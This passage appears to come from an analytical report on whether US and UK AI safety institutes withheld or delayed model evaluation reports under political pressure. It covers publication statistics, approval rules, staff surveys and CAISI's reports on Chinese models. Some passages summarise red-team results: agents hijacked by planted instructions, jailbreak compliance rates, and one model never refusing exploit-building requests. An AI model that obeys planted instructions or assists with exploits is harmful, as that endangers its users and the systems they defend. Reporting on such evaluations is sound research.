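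We can't compare the work done with the work published exactly. The September 2025 report on DeepSeek covers several models, so one publication may represent several evaluations. NIST also wrote of "40 such evaluations" right after describing its agreements with AI companies, so the total may not include Chinese models. If so, hardly any of the 40 had led to a public report, and the institute was keeping most of its results private long before Cairncross intervened.

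### Testing the silence

NIST's news list shows that the institute has kept publishing on AI models since June, although the instruction might have suggested it would stop. The table lists the reports on individual models published since Lutnick renamed the institute.

| Published | Models | Country |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| November 2025 or soon after | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
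| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| *9 June 2026* | *Journal reports the instruction to pause* | |
| July 2026 or soon after | GLM-5.2 | China |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the UK institute | China |
| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 (a news item, probably a third report) | China |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out in July 2026, only a week after the model. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have relaxed it or made exceptions. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

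Even complete silence would have been weak evidence. If an institute publishes at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing no reports in a given period:

P(0) = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the average number of reports a month, t is the number of months, and e is about 2.718. The institute published three reports in the 12 months before the instruction, or 0.25 a month. At that rate, the expected number for the six months from early June to early December was 1.5, and the chance of none was e^(−1.5), or 22%. It published two or three, so the rate did not fall.

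Three reports are also too few to establish a reliable rate, but we can estimate the chance of the gap without one. If three reports were scattered at random over 18 months, the chance that all three would appear in the first 12 would be (12 ÷ 18)³, or about 30%. At the old rate, the institute would have had to publish nothing for a full year before the probability of such a gap arising by chance fell to 5%.

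American models need their own test. NIST's list has no separate report on an American model since the renaming, either before or after the instruction, so there is no recent rate to compare with. The list does include a joint test with the UK institute of a model before its release, from the Biden years. One report in the 31 months between the institute's launch and the instruction implies an expected 0.19 reports over six months and an 82% chance of none. If the list omits a second such report, the chance of none falls to 68%. A complete ban would make it certain that no reports appeared, so the lack of reports on American models is at most about 1.5 times as likely with a ban as without one.

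Counting completed evaluations as published ones would have changed this result completely. Forty published reports in the 30 months to May 2026 would average 1.33 a month, or eight over six months, and the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 1 in 3,000. An investigator who took The Standing's figure at face value would have reported a near-certain finding.

The Poisson formula also assumes that reports appear independently. But the institute writes about a Chinese model when a Chinese company releases one, so reports come in clusters. With a longer record, an analyst could do better by calculating the share of important releases that led to a report. If the institute normally covered half of them, the chance of it skipping the next four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

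No version of this test can show why a report is missing or who was responsible. Intervention by Cairncross or Lutnick, objections from a company's lawyers, or a shortage of testers would all leave the same gap in the list. The institute also lost its director in July, which could have slowed its work even if nobody ordered a delay.

### A missing chapter

An institute can also publish a report and leave part of it out. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that the institute had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. NIST (2025) had found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American ones. The GLM-5.2 report covers general ability, cyberattacks, agent security and safeguards, but not propaganda. The Kimi K3 assessment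 doesn't cover propaganda either.

Khanna's description is accurate for both July reports, but the reason for the omission could differ between them. The two institutes explained that the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests. That limit does not apply to GLM-5.2, which the US institute downloaded and ran on its own servers. The AI Action Plan calls for the institute to publish evaluations of Chinese propaganda only "as appropriate", so it may have run the tests and chosen not to publish them, or it may not have run them. Comparing the contents pages of successive reports is a quick way to catch this kind of omission, which a count of reports would miss.

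### The case for silence and Budd's reply

There is a serious argument for keeping some results secret. Criminals could use a report that ranks models by their skill at breaking into computers to choose the best one for an attack. If testers find a new attack before a model's release, defenders need time to prepare. Under Trump's order, a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release and then extend it to selected "trusted partners", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Publishing the results during that period would defeat much of its purpose. Companies might also stop volunteering their unreleased models if the government described them in public.

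Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, took the opposite view in his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps run the order's new classified tests, had essential expertise, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the institute's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible".

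Budd's examples were mostly about Chinese models, so they support publishing reports that the institute has continued to publish. They give less support for publishing results on unreleased American models, where the security argument is strongest.

But the government's conduct since June weakens that argument for models already in use. CAISI reported in July that Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of building working exploits, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8. If such scores were too dangerous to publish, CAISI should not have put them in the appendix of a report about a Chinese model. It also disclosed that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten exploit-building tasks. That is arguably more useful to a criminal than the scores, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and it can't be withdrawn. But anyone could have discovered this by trying the model, so publishing it probably gave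 attackers little and warned businesses of a real risk.

Officials could meet most of the security concern by delaying a report until the model's release and removing the details of any working attack. Sedley similarly recommended that officials redact published research only for legal or security reasons that others can verify. If security, the official reason, explains the missing reports, summaries of American results should appear some time after the models do, without the dangerous details. If they never appear, even for models that companies replaced long ago, security becomes a much less convincing explanation.

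### Unanswered letters and refused records

Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why the institute had removed the May notice and why it had been blocked from publishing its assessments. No public reply to him or to Budd is known, though officials sometimes answer such letters privately. Khanna's party was in the minority in the House, so he could not compel an answer on his own.

In late November, NIST's page for the institute still listed evaluating American systems among its tasks. In early December, the newest items on the news list were about methods, including draft guidance on evaluation and advice on responding to incidents. There was still no separate report on an American model.

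The obvious next step is to request records. Sedley's wording is a good starting point because he asked for lists rather than the studies themselves. A request to an AI institute might read: "For each model evaluation completed since June 2025, please give the date of completion and the date of publication, if any." An official can answer that without revealing how to attack anything. If even the models' names are confidential, monthly counts could still be compared with the published reports. Asking for a short period also makes the request harder to refuse on grounds of cost.

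Persistence can get a withheld report published, but slowly. In another of Sedley's cases, someone asked the environment department in December 2013 for a study of how fracking (drilling for shale gas) would affect the rural economy. The department released it in July 2014 with large sections blacked out. The Information Commissioner then ordered it to publish the full text, which it did in July 2015, about 19 months after the first request. Most AI models would be replaced sooner than that, so a report on one would by then be mainly of historical interest.

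Requests for information about AI testing have met stronger resistance in Washington. In early November 2026, the National Cyber Director's office refused to hand over key documents about the government's voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The documents concern the new framework rather than the institute's unpublished reports, but they might show how the director, who reportedly ordered the pause, meant to treat public results.

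A refused request barely changes the odds that the ministry influenced the institute. Nobody outside has looked at the records, and officials refuse requests about national security so routinely that a refusal is almost as likely when they have nothing to hide. A thorough search that finds nothing does lower the odds, so the register should list refused requests separately from those that came back empty.

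## Establishing who must approve a publication, and how staff say approval is used

Where approval rules are public, they show who had the power to hold up a particular report, even if officials refuse to say who did. Outsiders can also compare the rules with what happened. If a press office has no authority over research findings and still held a report for three months, a slow technical review can't be the explanation. The American rules are long and mostly public, while the British rules are general, and no known rule names who approves the UK institute's reports.

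### From draft to release at NIST

The US institute's staff work for NIST, which reviews its scientists' papers before they go to a publisher. According to NIST's guide for outside co-authors, five people typically read each manuscript: the author's group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of the Editorial Review Board. The board's chair then makes a quick final check. The reviewers ask whether the data support the conclusions, whether the paper states the uncertainty, and whether the text is clear, complete and unbiased. The people in these roles are normally career staff, although NIST once described the review boards as responsible to its director, whom the president appoints.

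Under one of the rules, NIST doesn't evaluate commercial products without a formal agreement, and its authors should avoid product names. Yet the institute's reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 evaluate named commercial products, and nothing suggests that the Chinese companies agreed to the evaluations. The reports presumably had an exemption or followed a different approval route. An investigator would want to know which, because an official could cite the rule to block an unwelcome report after ignoring it for welcome ones.

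NIST has since streamlined many of the reviews, according to the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025). The detailed order on reviewing research is on NIST's internal network, so outsiders can't check who now has to approve what. There is also no known public rule for the institute's own evaluation reports, as opposed to journal papers.

But the process does leave records. NIST handles reviews in an electronic system that shows authors and managers who the reviewers are and how far a manuscript has got. According to the department's plan, NIST intends to search the system's data for steps where reviews are slow. An outsider could therefore request the date of each step in the review of the institute's manuscripts without asking for their contents.

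### Research papers and official communications

The Department of Commerce's *Public Communications* (2008), an order that applies to NIST, divides staff publications into two main categories. A "fundamental research communication" presents results of a kind scientists ordinarily publish and contains nothing proprietary, classified or restricted by law. Almost everything else that staff produce for the public as part of their jobs, including every press release, is an "official communication".

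The head of NIST, or someone he designates, must approve both research and official communications. For research, NIST's procedures must not let approval depend on the policy, budget or management implications of the findings. Official communications don't have that protection. If they are meant for the media, a public affairs office must also approve them, and the Secretary's Office of Public Affairs decides on nationwide releases. Press officers may help with presentation and style but may not alter the substance of the science.

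Much of an AI institute's work could fall outside the protected category. A report on an unreleased model is likely to contain the company's information. A report that discusses policy, such as whether agencies should buy Chinese models, is not fundamental research under the order, even if its data are good. The author's immediate supervisor decides which category applies, so an investigator should ask how the supervisor classified a missing report before asking who stopped it.

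The order requires approval "in a timely manner" but doesn't set a number of days. NWSEO, the union for National Weather Service staff, had objected to a draft because it set no time limit for the approving official. The final version sets only one fixed limit, 14 days, for what employees write in their own time.

The rules for refusals are clearer. A scientist has 45 days to appeal in writing and should get a written ruling within two working days. If the official gave no reason for the refusal, the scientist can ask for one and must receive it within two working days. An appeal therefore creates a dated document that an outsider can request, but a scientist can't appeal if the official never answers.

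The order is old but seems to be current. The Department of Commerce's *Updates*, a list of changes to its orders, shows no revision to this order between January 2022 and October 2026.

Political appointees can therefore stop a report by the US institute at several points:

- NIST's director can refuse approval, though not because of a research paper's policy implications.
- The Secretary's press office can refuse to release an official communication nationwide.
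- The Deputy Secretary can uphold a refusal by either of them on appeal.
- The White House has no role in these procedures, but the reported instruction of June 2026 to pause public reports came from there.

An investigator who followed only the written procedure would have missed the most important intervention that anyone has reported.

### What the "gold standard science" order changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on 23 May 2025. It gave appointees more power after publication but did not create a new political sign-off beforehand. Each agency head must put a senior appointee, normally a political one, in charge of handling alleged violations of the order and of the agency's other rules on scientific information. The process can lead to corrections to published work. The appointee may consult scientists when designing it but does not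 have to.

FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, objects in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that the order contains nothing to prevent political interference before publication. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Not So Happy Anniversary* reports scientists' fears that appointees will target work that doesn't suit the administration. The White House argues that the previous administration had politicised science, and it told agencies to protect staff who hold dissenting scientific opinions. Authors who know that an appointee could correct their AI report may soften its conclusions in advance, even if no appointee ever corrects one.

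The order could also help outsiders, because it requires agencies to publish the data and analysis behind findings that will have a "clear and substantial effect" on important public policies or private decisions. Tests of the leading AI models arguably qualify. But the order makes exceptions for national security and confidential business information, and for national security work the agency head alone decides whether it applies at all.

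The order also weakened protections against interference. In March 2024, NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) had explicitly banned political interference and required clearance procedures to forbid "censorship, unreasonable delay, and suppression". Trump temporarily restored the policies of January 2021 and told agencies to revoke documents issued under a 2021 memorandum by President Biden. NIST had listed that memorandum among its references. In August 2025, NIST was rewriting its rules, and the Department of Commerce had paused its own integrity order, issued five days before Trump took office. That month, NIST's website still had a policy that research should be free from political allegiances "not essential to the practice of science". It is unclear whether the more specific 2024 ban still applies.

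The replacement, the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), took effect on 19 August 2026. It defines research misconduct but not political interference. Misconduct includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. An official who cut an awkward chapter from a report might therefore break the rule, but one who withheld the whole report probably wouldn't. The official who oversees the policy reports to the Deputy Secretary, but complaints about people working directly under the Secretary or Deputy Secretary go to the department's inspector general.

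### The British rules

The founding paper's promise to share test results "as appropriate" is the nearest thing to a public rule on releasing the UK institute's findings. No known published rule sets out the grounds for refusing a report or how long the decision may take. Because the institute is part of a ministry, a minister can stop a report at any point before release. Outsiders have to rely on the general rules for civil servants.

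Those rules protect a report's accuracy better than they protect its release. The Civil Service Code requires officials to set out the facts truthfully, and the Ministerial Code forbids ministers from asking them to do otherwise. If a minister asked a tester to lower a model's score for hacking ability, the tester could refuse and could complain to the independent Civil Service Commission. But civil servants may not disclose official information without authority, and they must get clearance for publications that draw on it. If a minister withholds an accurate report and a scientist publishes it without authority, the scientist is the one who has broken the code.

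Social research has a firmer rule. Under the protocol of the government's social research profession, departments should publish within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version. The institute's surveys of how people use chatbots look like social research, but its tests of whether a model can break into a network do not, and it isn't known to apply the protocol to either. Official statistics have even stronger protection, because a senior statistician rather than a minister decides when to release them. Twelve weeks is still a reasonable yardstick for the institute's other work, and an investigator can ask for an explanation when a report takes much longer.

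Elections also cause some delays. Before a general election, civil servants avoid announcements that could influence voters or appear partisan. In 2024 this period ran from 25 May to 4 July, so an investigator should expect fewer publications in those six weeks and not attribute the drop to the ministry. Shorter restrictions apply before local elections, usually in spring. If a report due in June 2024 was still unpublished in October, the election doesn't explain why.

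Interference is harder to establish in Britain partly because Britain has so few rules against it. A British minister who refused to approve a research paper because of its policy implications might not be violating any published rule, whereas an American official who did the same would be violating a written order.

### What companies can hold back

AI companies can also have a say in what an institute publishes about their models. NIST announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 without publishing their text. The British government published memoranda of understanding with both companies in 2025, but these describe shared aims in general terms and don't specify who approves a test report. Outsiders therefore can't tell to what extent gaps in the institutes' publications are due to promises to companies.

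The details matter because confidentiality terms vary widely. A company might have 30 days to remove trade secrets from a draft, after which the institute is free to publish, or it might have to approve the whole text, with no deadline. The company alone could have caused an eight-month delay under the second arrangement, but under the first, a delay that long would point to some other cause.

The American consortium has a better-documented legal basis. Federal law forbids a laboratory to disclose trade secrets that a partner supplies under a cooperative research and development agreement, the type of contract that members sign. It also lets the laboratory withhold, for up to five years, results that would have been trade secrets had a company supplied them. A laboratory could lawfully use that power to refuse a records request for test data long after the models were obsolete.

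Such terms can limit the partners' publications too, as the consortium's clearance rule for opinion articles does. An investigator should check whether the publication clause of any such agreement sets a fixed number of days for review, limits objections to a closed list, and specifies whether silence counts as consent. Research contracts routinely include checks for patents and trade secrets, but not an open-ended right to approve a partner's opinions.

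### Four kinds of review

A report may need technical, security, commercial and political approval, and an official may call all four "review". The table sets out what is publicly known about each.

| Review | Who reviews | Criteria | Deadline | Reasons recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | US: managers, technical reviewers and editorial board. UK: no public rule | US: sound data, stated uncertainty, clear and unbiased text. UK: no public rule | US: "timely". UK: none public | US: the internal system tracks progress, and authors can demand reasons for a refusal. UK: no public rule |
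| Security | US: officials with authority to classify. UK: no public rule for the institute's reports | US: damage to national security, for classified material. No public rule in either country for unclassified findings | None public | US: yes, if classified. Otherwise no public rule |
| Company confidentiality | The company and the institute, under their agreement | Trade secrets, and whatever else the agreement covers | Unpublished | Unknown |
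| Political | US: NIST's director and the Secretary's press office. UK: ministers and their officials | US: none may be applied to research papers. UK: no public rule | US: "timely". UK: none public | US: authors can demand reasons for a refusal. UK: no public rule |

Someone with a political objection has an incentive to present it as one of the other three, most obviously security. A 2009 executive order bars American officials from classifying information merely to avoid embarrassment, but they can still hold back an unclassified report.

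The best way to separate the reviews is to find out when each began and ended. Suppose technical reviewers took three weeks over a report, security officials took two and the company took four. If the report came out eight months after the team finished it, about six months remain unexplained, even if the reviews ran one after another. This narrows the period that officials have to account for, but it doesn't prove that a minister caused the delay.

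### What NIST's staff said in 2023

Rules show who may stop a report, but only the people who work under those rules know how managers use them. The closest available evidence on the US institute comes from a survey of all NIST staff in May 2023, six months before the institute was announced. *NIST Scientific Integrity Program Annual Report* (Andrews and Zwolak, 2024) records replies from 373 of 3,416 federal employees (10.9%) and only 33 of 4,646 associates (0.7%), a group that includes guest researchers.

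| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists are protected from intimidation or coercion to alter findings | 86% | 4% |
| I can speak openly about NIST's science in my official role without fear of retaliation | 75% | 9% |
| My managers consistently back staff who take defensible but controversial positions | 46% | 7% |
| I can predict how long it will take to clear a paper | 27% | 38% |

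The remaining respondents were neutral, had no basis to judge or didn't answer. Almost 35% said they had no basis to judge the statement about managers' support, perhaps because they had never seen a controversial case.

Few respondents reported coercion, but many found the timing of approval unpredictable. This makes delay weaker evidence of political influence, since NIST's papers were evidently subject to erratic delays anyway. In written comments, some respondents called the editorial review too slow, and several complained that managers demanded authorship on papers to which they had contributed nothing. In ten of the 80 comments on the integrity policy, respondents said that NIST had unwritten rules that contradicted it. These complaints are serious, but they mostly concern supervisors and bureaucracy rather than politicians.

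Formal complaints were rare. NIST's scientific integrity officer received one allegation in the 16 months to September 2023 and dismissed it as a scientific disagreement. In the following year, Andrews and Zwolak recorded five concerns. Two were about undue influence and involved delays in approval, but the officer found that undue influence had not caused either delay. These low numbers are weak evidence that little was wrong, because 73% of the survey's respondents didn't know how to report a concern about scientific integrity. Andrews is the officer who receives the complaints and also runs the survey, so neither source is fully independent of NIST.

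NIST prepared a second survey in August 2025 with nearly all the same questions. It could show whether staff had become more afraid of retaliation, or found approval slower, since the change of president. NIST promised to post a summary, but no results are known. *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy* (Fung, Hall and colleagues, 2025) covers only the method of a separate survey about the new clearance process. The results of both surveys would be worth requesting.

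Even full results from the 2025 survey could not separate the AI institute's answers from the rest of NIST's, because the questionnaire has no question about which part of NIST people work in. The results would also exclude people who had already resigned. If the most worried staff left first, the average answer could improve while conditions got worse.

### Surveys of other researchers

Three surveys outside NIST asked more directly about suppression or political pressure. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman and colleagues, 2020) analyses a 2018 survey of scientists at 16 US federal agencies. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and Iowa State University invited more than 63,000 people and received 4,211 replies, a response rate of about 7%. In one of the few direct measurements of anticipation, roughly a fifth of respondents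 said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, without being explicitly told to.

*A survey of suppression of public health information by Australian governments* (Yazahmeidi and Holman, 2007) asked public health academics whether governments had interfered with their work. Of the 302 respondents (a 46% response rate), 64 (21%) described a total of 142 incidents. In about two-thirds of the incidents, governments had sanitised, delayed or prohibited a publication. The information most often concerned failings in health services. Respondents said the government had succeeded in 87% of cases.

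McCrabb and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, surveyed researchers from 208 published trials of ways to improve health behaviour, such as programmes to help people stop smoking. Of the 104 who replied, half of those surveyed, 18% said a funder had tried at least once to suppress findings from the trial, and 9% said a funder had been reluctant to publish because the results were unfavourable.

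The Australian 21% is the share of academics who had experienced an incident over several years of work, whereas the trial authors' 18% covers only one trial per author. McCrabb and colleagues also started from published papers, so they could not count cases where a funder had prevented publication altogether. Their 18% is probably too low as a result, although authors with a grievance may have been more willing to reply, which would have raised it.

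These surveys show that funders pressure researchers often enough to take seriously, and more often to change or delay a publication than to invent data. Their rates can't be applied directly to an AI institute. For a politically awkward report, an investigator might reasonably start with a chance of influence well above 1%, but can't use a survey of Australian health academics to choose between 10% and 30%.

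### Who chooses to answer

Self-selection occurs when the people who reply to a survey differ from those who don't in ways that affect the answers. It can skew the results in either direction. Scientists with complaints may be more eager to answer an advocacy group's survey, while frightened staff may avoid one that their employer runs.

Suppose 5% of an agency's staff have experienced political pressure. If 20% of those staff answer a survey and 10% of the other staff do, 9.5% of respondents will report pressure. If the affected staff are afraid and only 5% of them answer, while the other staff respond at the same rate, the result falls to 2.6%. The two results differ almost fourfold, although the true share is 5% in both cases.

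A large sample doesn't correct for a low response rate. Goldman and colleagues had ten times as many respondents as the NIST survey, but a similarly small share of the people they invited replied. A better check is to compare people who answered at once with those who answered only after a reminder. If the late group reports much less pressure, those who never replied may have experienced less still. Repeating the same questions in a later survey also helps, because a change in the answers is informative if similar people answered both times.

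No public survey of this kind is known for staff at any AI institute. The UK's annual Civil Service People Survey asks whether staff feel safe to challenge the way their organisation does things, but it doesn't ask about suppressed findings. An institute with a few dozen researchers is also hard to survey anonymously, since job title and length of service could identify most of them.

One solution is randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes", whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but the overall share can still be estimated:

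estimated share under pressure = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1

If 24 of 40 researchers (60%) answer "yes", the estimated share of staff under pressure is 20%. The method makes this estimate less precise. With only 40 people, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so the result would be compatible with no pressure or with pressure on nearly half the staff. The method would work better if several institutes ran the survey together.

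### Weighing an unnamed source

Since there is no survey, most testimony about AI institutes comes from unnamed people quoted in the press. It helps to separate a source's claims about what happened, who ordered it, and why. A researcher can know first-hand that her report never came out, but she may have heard who stopped it only from her manager and may be guessing at the reason.

The three claims therefore need separate likelihood ratios. For example, the evidence that NIST withheld its red-teaming report is strong, but the evidence that it did so for political reasons comes from unnamed sources who may not have taken part in the decision.

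An anonymous account is more credible if the source was in the meeting or on the email chain, gave details that others could check, and described events before a dispute made them useful to one side. It also helps if the account includes something awkward for the source's own side. The former NIST employee who said that similar studies had been hard to release under Biden too was more believable on that point than if they had blamed only Trump's officials.

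Readers can infer little about a source's honesty from anonymity alone. A serving official who speaks about a suppressed report can lose her job, so requiring every source to be named would exclude many of the people who know most. But a source whom nobody can identify faces no consequences for being wrong. The journalist knows who the source is and can judge their reliability, while the reader usually has only a phrase such as "a person familiar with the matter", which could describe someone who wrote the report or someone who only heard about it.

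An investigator who speaks to a source directly can ask which office had the draft in March and what it asked the source to change. The investigator can then compare the answer with NIST's review dates, a saved draft or a second witness. Asking whether there was political pressure is less useful because it invites an opinion. In a small team, specific details can also reveal who talked, so using them to request documents may be safer than publishing them.

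## Comparing findings the parent would welcome with findings it would not

No AI institute is known to have surveyed its staff about political pressure, but an institute's published findings may still show signs of it. If a ministry blocks or delays unwelcome findings, welcome ones should be more numerous, appear sooner and be announced more prominently.

An investigator codes each finding as welcome to the ministry, unwelcome or mixed, using the predictions about the ministry's motives that she wrote down beforehand. She codes findings rather than whole reports because one report can contain both good and bad news for the ministry. She should read the technical results before the press release, since press officers choose which results to put first.

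Here is an invented example for an institute that completed 40 findings in two years.

| | Published within three months | Not published by then | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Unwelcome | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The institute promptly published 80% of the welcome findings and 40% of the unwelcome ones. If the 24 prompt publications had been spread over the 40 findings at random, a gap at least this large in the ministry's favour would have occurred about 1.1% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The gap could still have an innocent cause. For example, staff may recheck a result that will embarrass a company, and the company may take longer to reply.

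The greater difficulty is that outsiders usually see only the published findings. If an institute published 16 welcome findings and 8 unwelcome ones, the ministry might have held back bad news. But the counts would be the same if the institute had completed 32 welcome findings and 16 unwelcome ones and promptly published half of each. Telling the two cases apart requires some record of unpublished work.

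### How the choice of models can bias a sound record

An institute can also mislead readers without suppressing anything or making an error. Suppose 20 American and 20 Chinese models come out in a year, and five of the American models and ten of the Chinese ones have a serious security fault. The institute randomly selects 16 of the Chinese models and four of the American ones, and its tests find the fault in every tested model that has it.

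| | Models released | Models with the fault | Models tested | Faults expected in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Chinese | 20 | 10 | 16 | 8 |

Chinese models account for two-thirds of the real faults but eight of the nine in the institute's record. A careful reader could correct for this by comparing the rates, which are one in four for American models and eight in 16 for Chinese models. If the institute had tested no American models, this comparison would be impossible, and readers might assume American models were safe because no faults had been reported.

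The choice of comparison models and tasks can also affect the result. Comparing one company's best model with the best model from any of four rivals gives the rivals more chances to win, and a test suite heavy in one skill favours models trained for that skill. An investigator should ask who chose the models, comparisons and tasks, and whether they chose them before seeing any results.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

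The US institute, then called CAISI, published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. Its parent, the Commerce Department, could be expected to welcome bad news about DeepSeek. In January, Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for Commerce Secretary, had accused the company of stealing American technology, The Washington Times (2025) reported. A letter to him dated 1 August, on a U.S. Senate (2025) website, also raised concerns about DeepSeek's security vulnerabilities and the possible exposure of Americans' data.

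CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some public and some private. The main results were:

- The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more.
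- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their data, an attack called agent hijacking.
- With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals), that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.

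Lutnick's statement appears near the top of NIST's announcement, above the key findings. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a slightly different version that he posted on X the next day. The table compares his claims with CAISI's results. Individual benchmark scores come from a table that CAISI published that December.

| Lutnick's claim | What CAISI measured | Does the claim go beyond the data? |
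|---|---|---|
| "American AI dominates" | The best American model won on almost every benchmark | Yes. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks in the December table, and beat gpt-oss on six |
| DeepSeek is "trailing far behind" | On Cybench, a hacking test, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, Opus 4 scored 90.2% and V3.1 89% | Partly. It is true of hacking but not of general knowledge |
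| "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" | Three models from one Chinese company had serious security weaknesses | Yes. CAISI tested no other foreign company |
| "Allowing our adversaries to control AI" is a serious risk (on X) | Performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption | Yes. This is an opinion about policy, and no benchmark measured control |

Lutnick's post on X was more careful in one respect, because he added that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering", as CAISI had found.

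NIST's own summary also overstated the cost result. It says DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption", but the cost result concerns only one American model. Tom's Hardware then reported that American models in general cost around 35% less to run. A coder working from the press coverage would therefore record a broader and more welcome finding than CAISI made.

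### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

The second report had no statement from Lutnick. CAISI published it on 12 December 2025, 36 days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, Kimi scored 56.2% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%.

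CAISI called Kimi "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits most of the table, but not CVE-Bench, a cyber test on which Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7%. CAISI also left out of its key findings that Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5, 93.1% to 91.8%, on a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems. Both choices of emphasis suit the Commerce Department, but CAISI published the full scores, so readers can check its summary against them.

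CAISI was more even-handed about propaganda. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test when asked in Chinese, 7% when asked in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI reported the favourable English result alongside the unfavourable Chinese one, though a ministry that wanted to frighten American buyers would have preferred the Chinese figure alone.

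### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

In its report of 1 May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five subject areas. The table gives five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
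| Moving software to another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. The chance that model i solves task j is:

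p(i,j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has an even chance of solving the task. CAISI then converted ability to a points scale on which V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times V4 Pro's.

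DeepSeek's own figures suggested a much smaller lag, of about two months. One possible reason is that developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, and two of CAISI's benchmarks were private or nearly so. Another is that CAISI's choice of tasks happened to favour the American models. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks. But the combined score gives each subject area equal weight, and V4 Pro did badly on the only benchmark for hacking and the only one for abstract reasoning. Its hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only a sample of the challenges.

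CAISI took steps to guard against bias. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so nobody could drop one after seeing the scores, though this doesn't show that the set was balanced. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result, which makes it unlikely that a faulty set-up lowered the model's scores.

The cost result is the most informative because it contradicts what NIST had announced seven months earlier. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini under a stated rule excluding American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per unit of text. The cost result was plainly unwelcome to a department that promotes American AI, yet CAISI listed it among the key findings.

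### Later reports on Chinese models

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 also contained findings favorable to a Chinese company. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later, which left little time for anyone to hold it back (CAISI, 2026).

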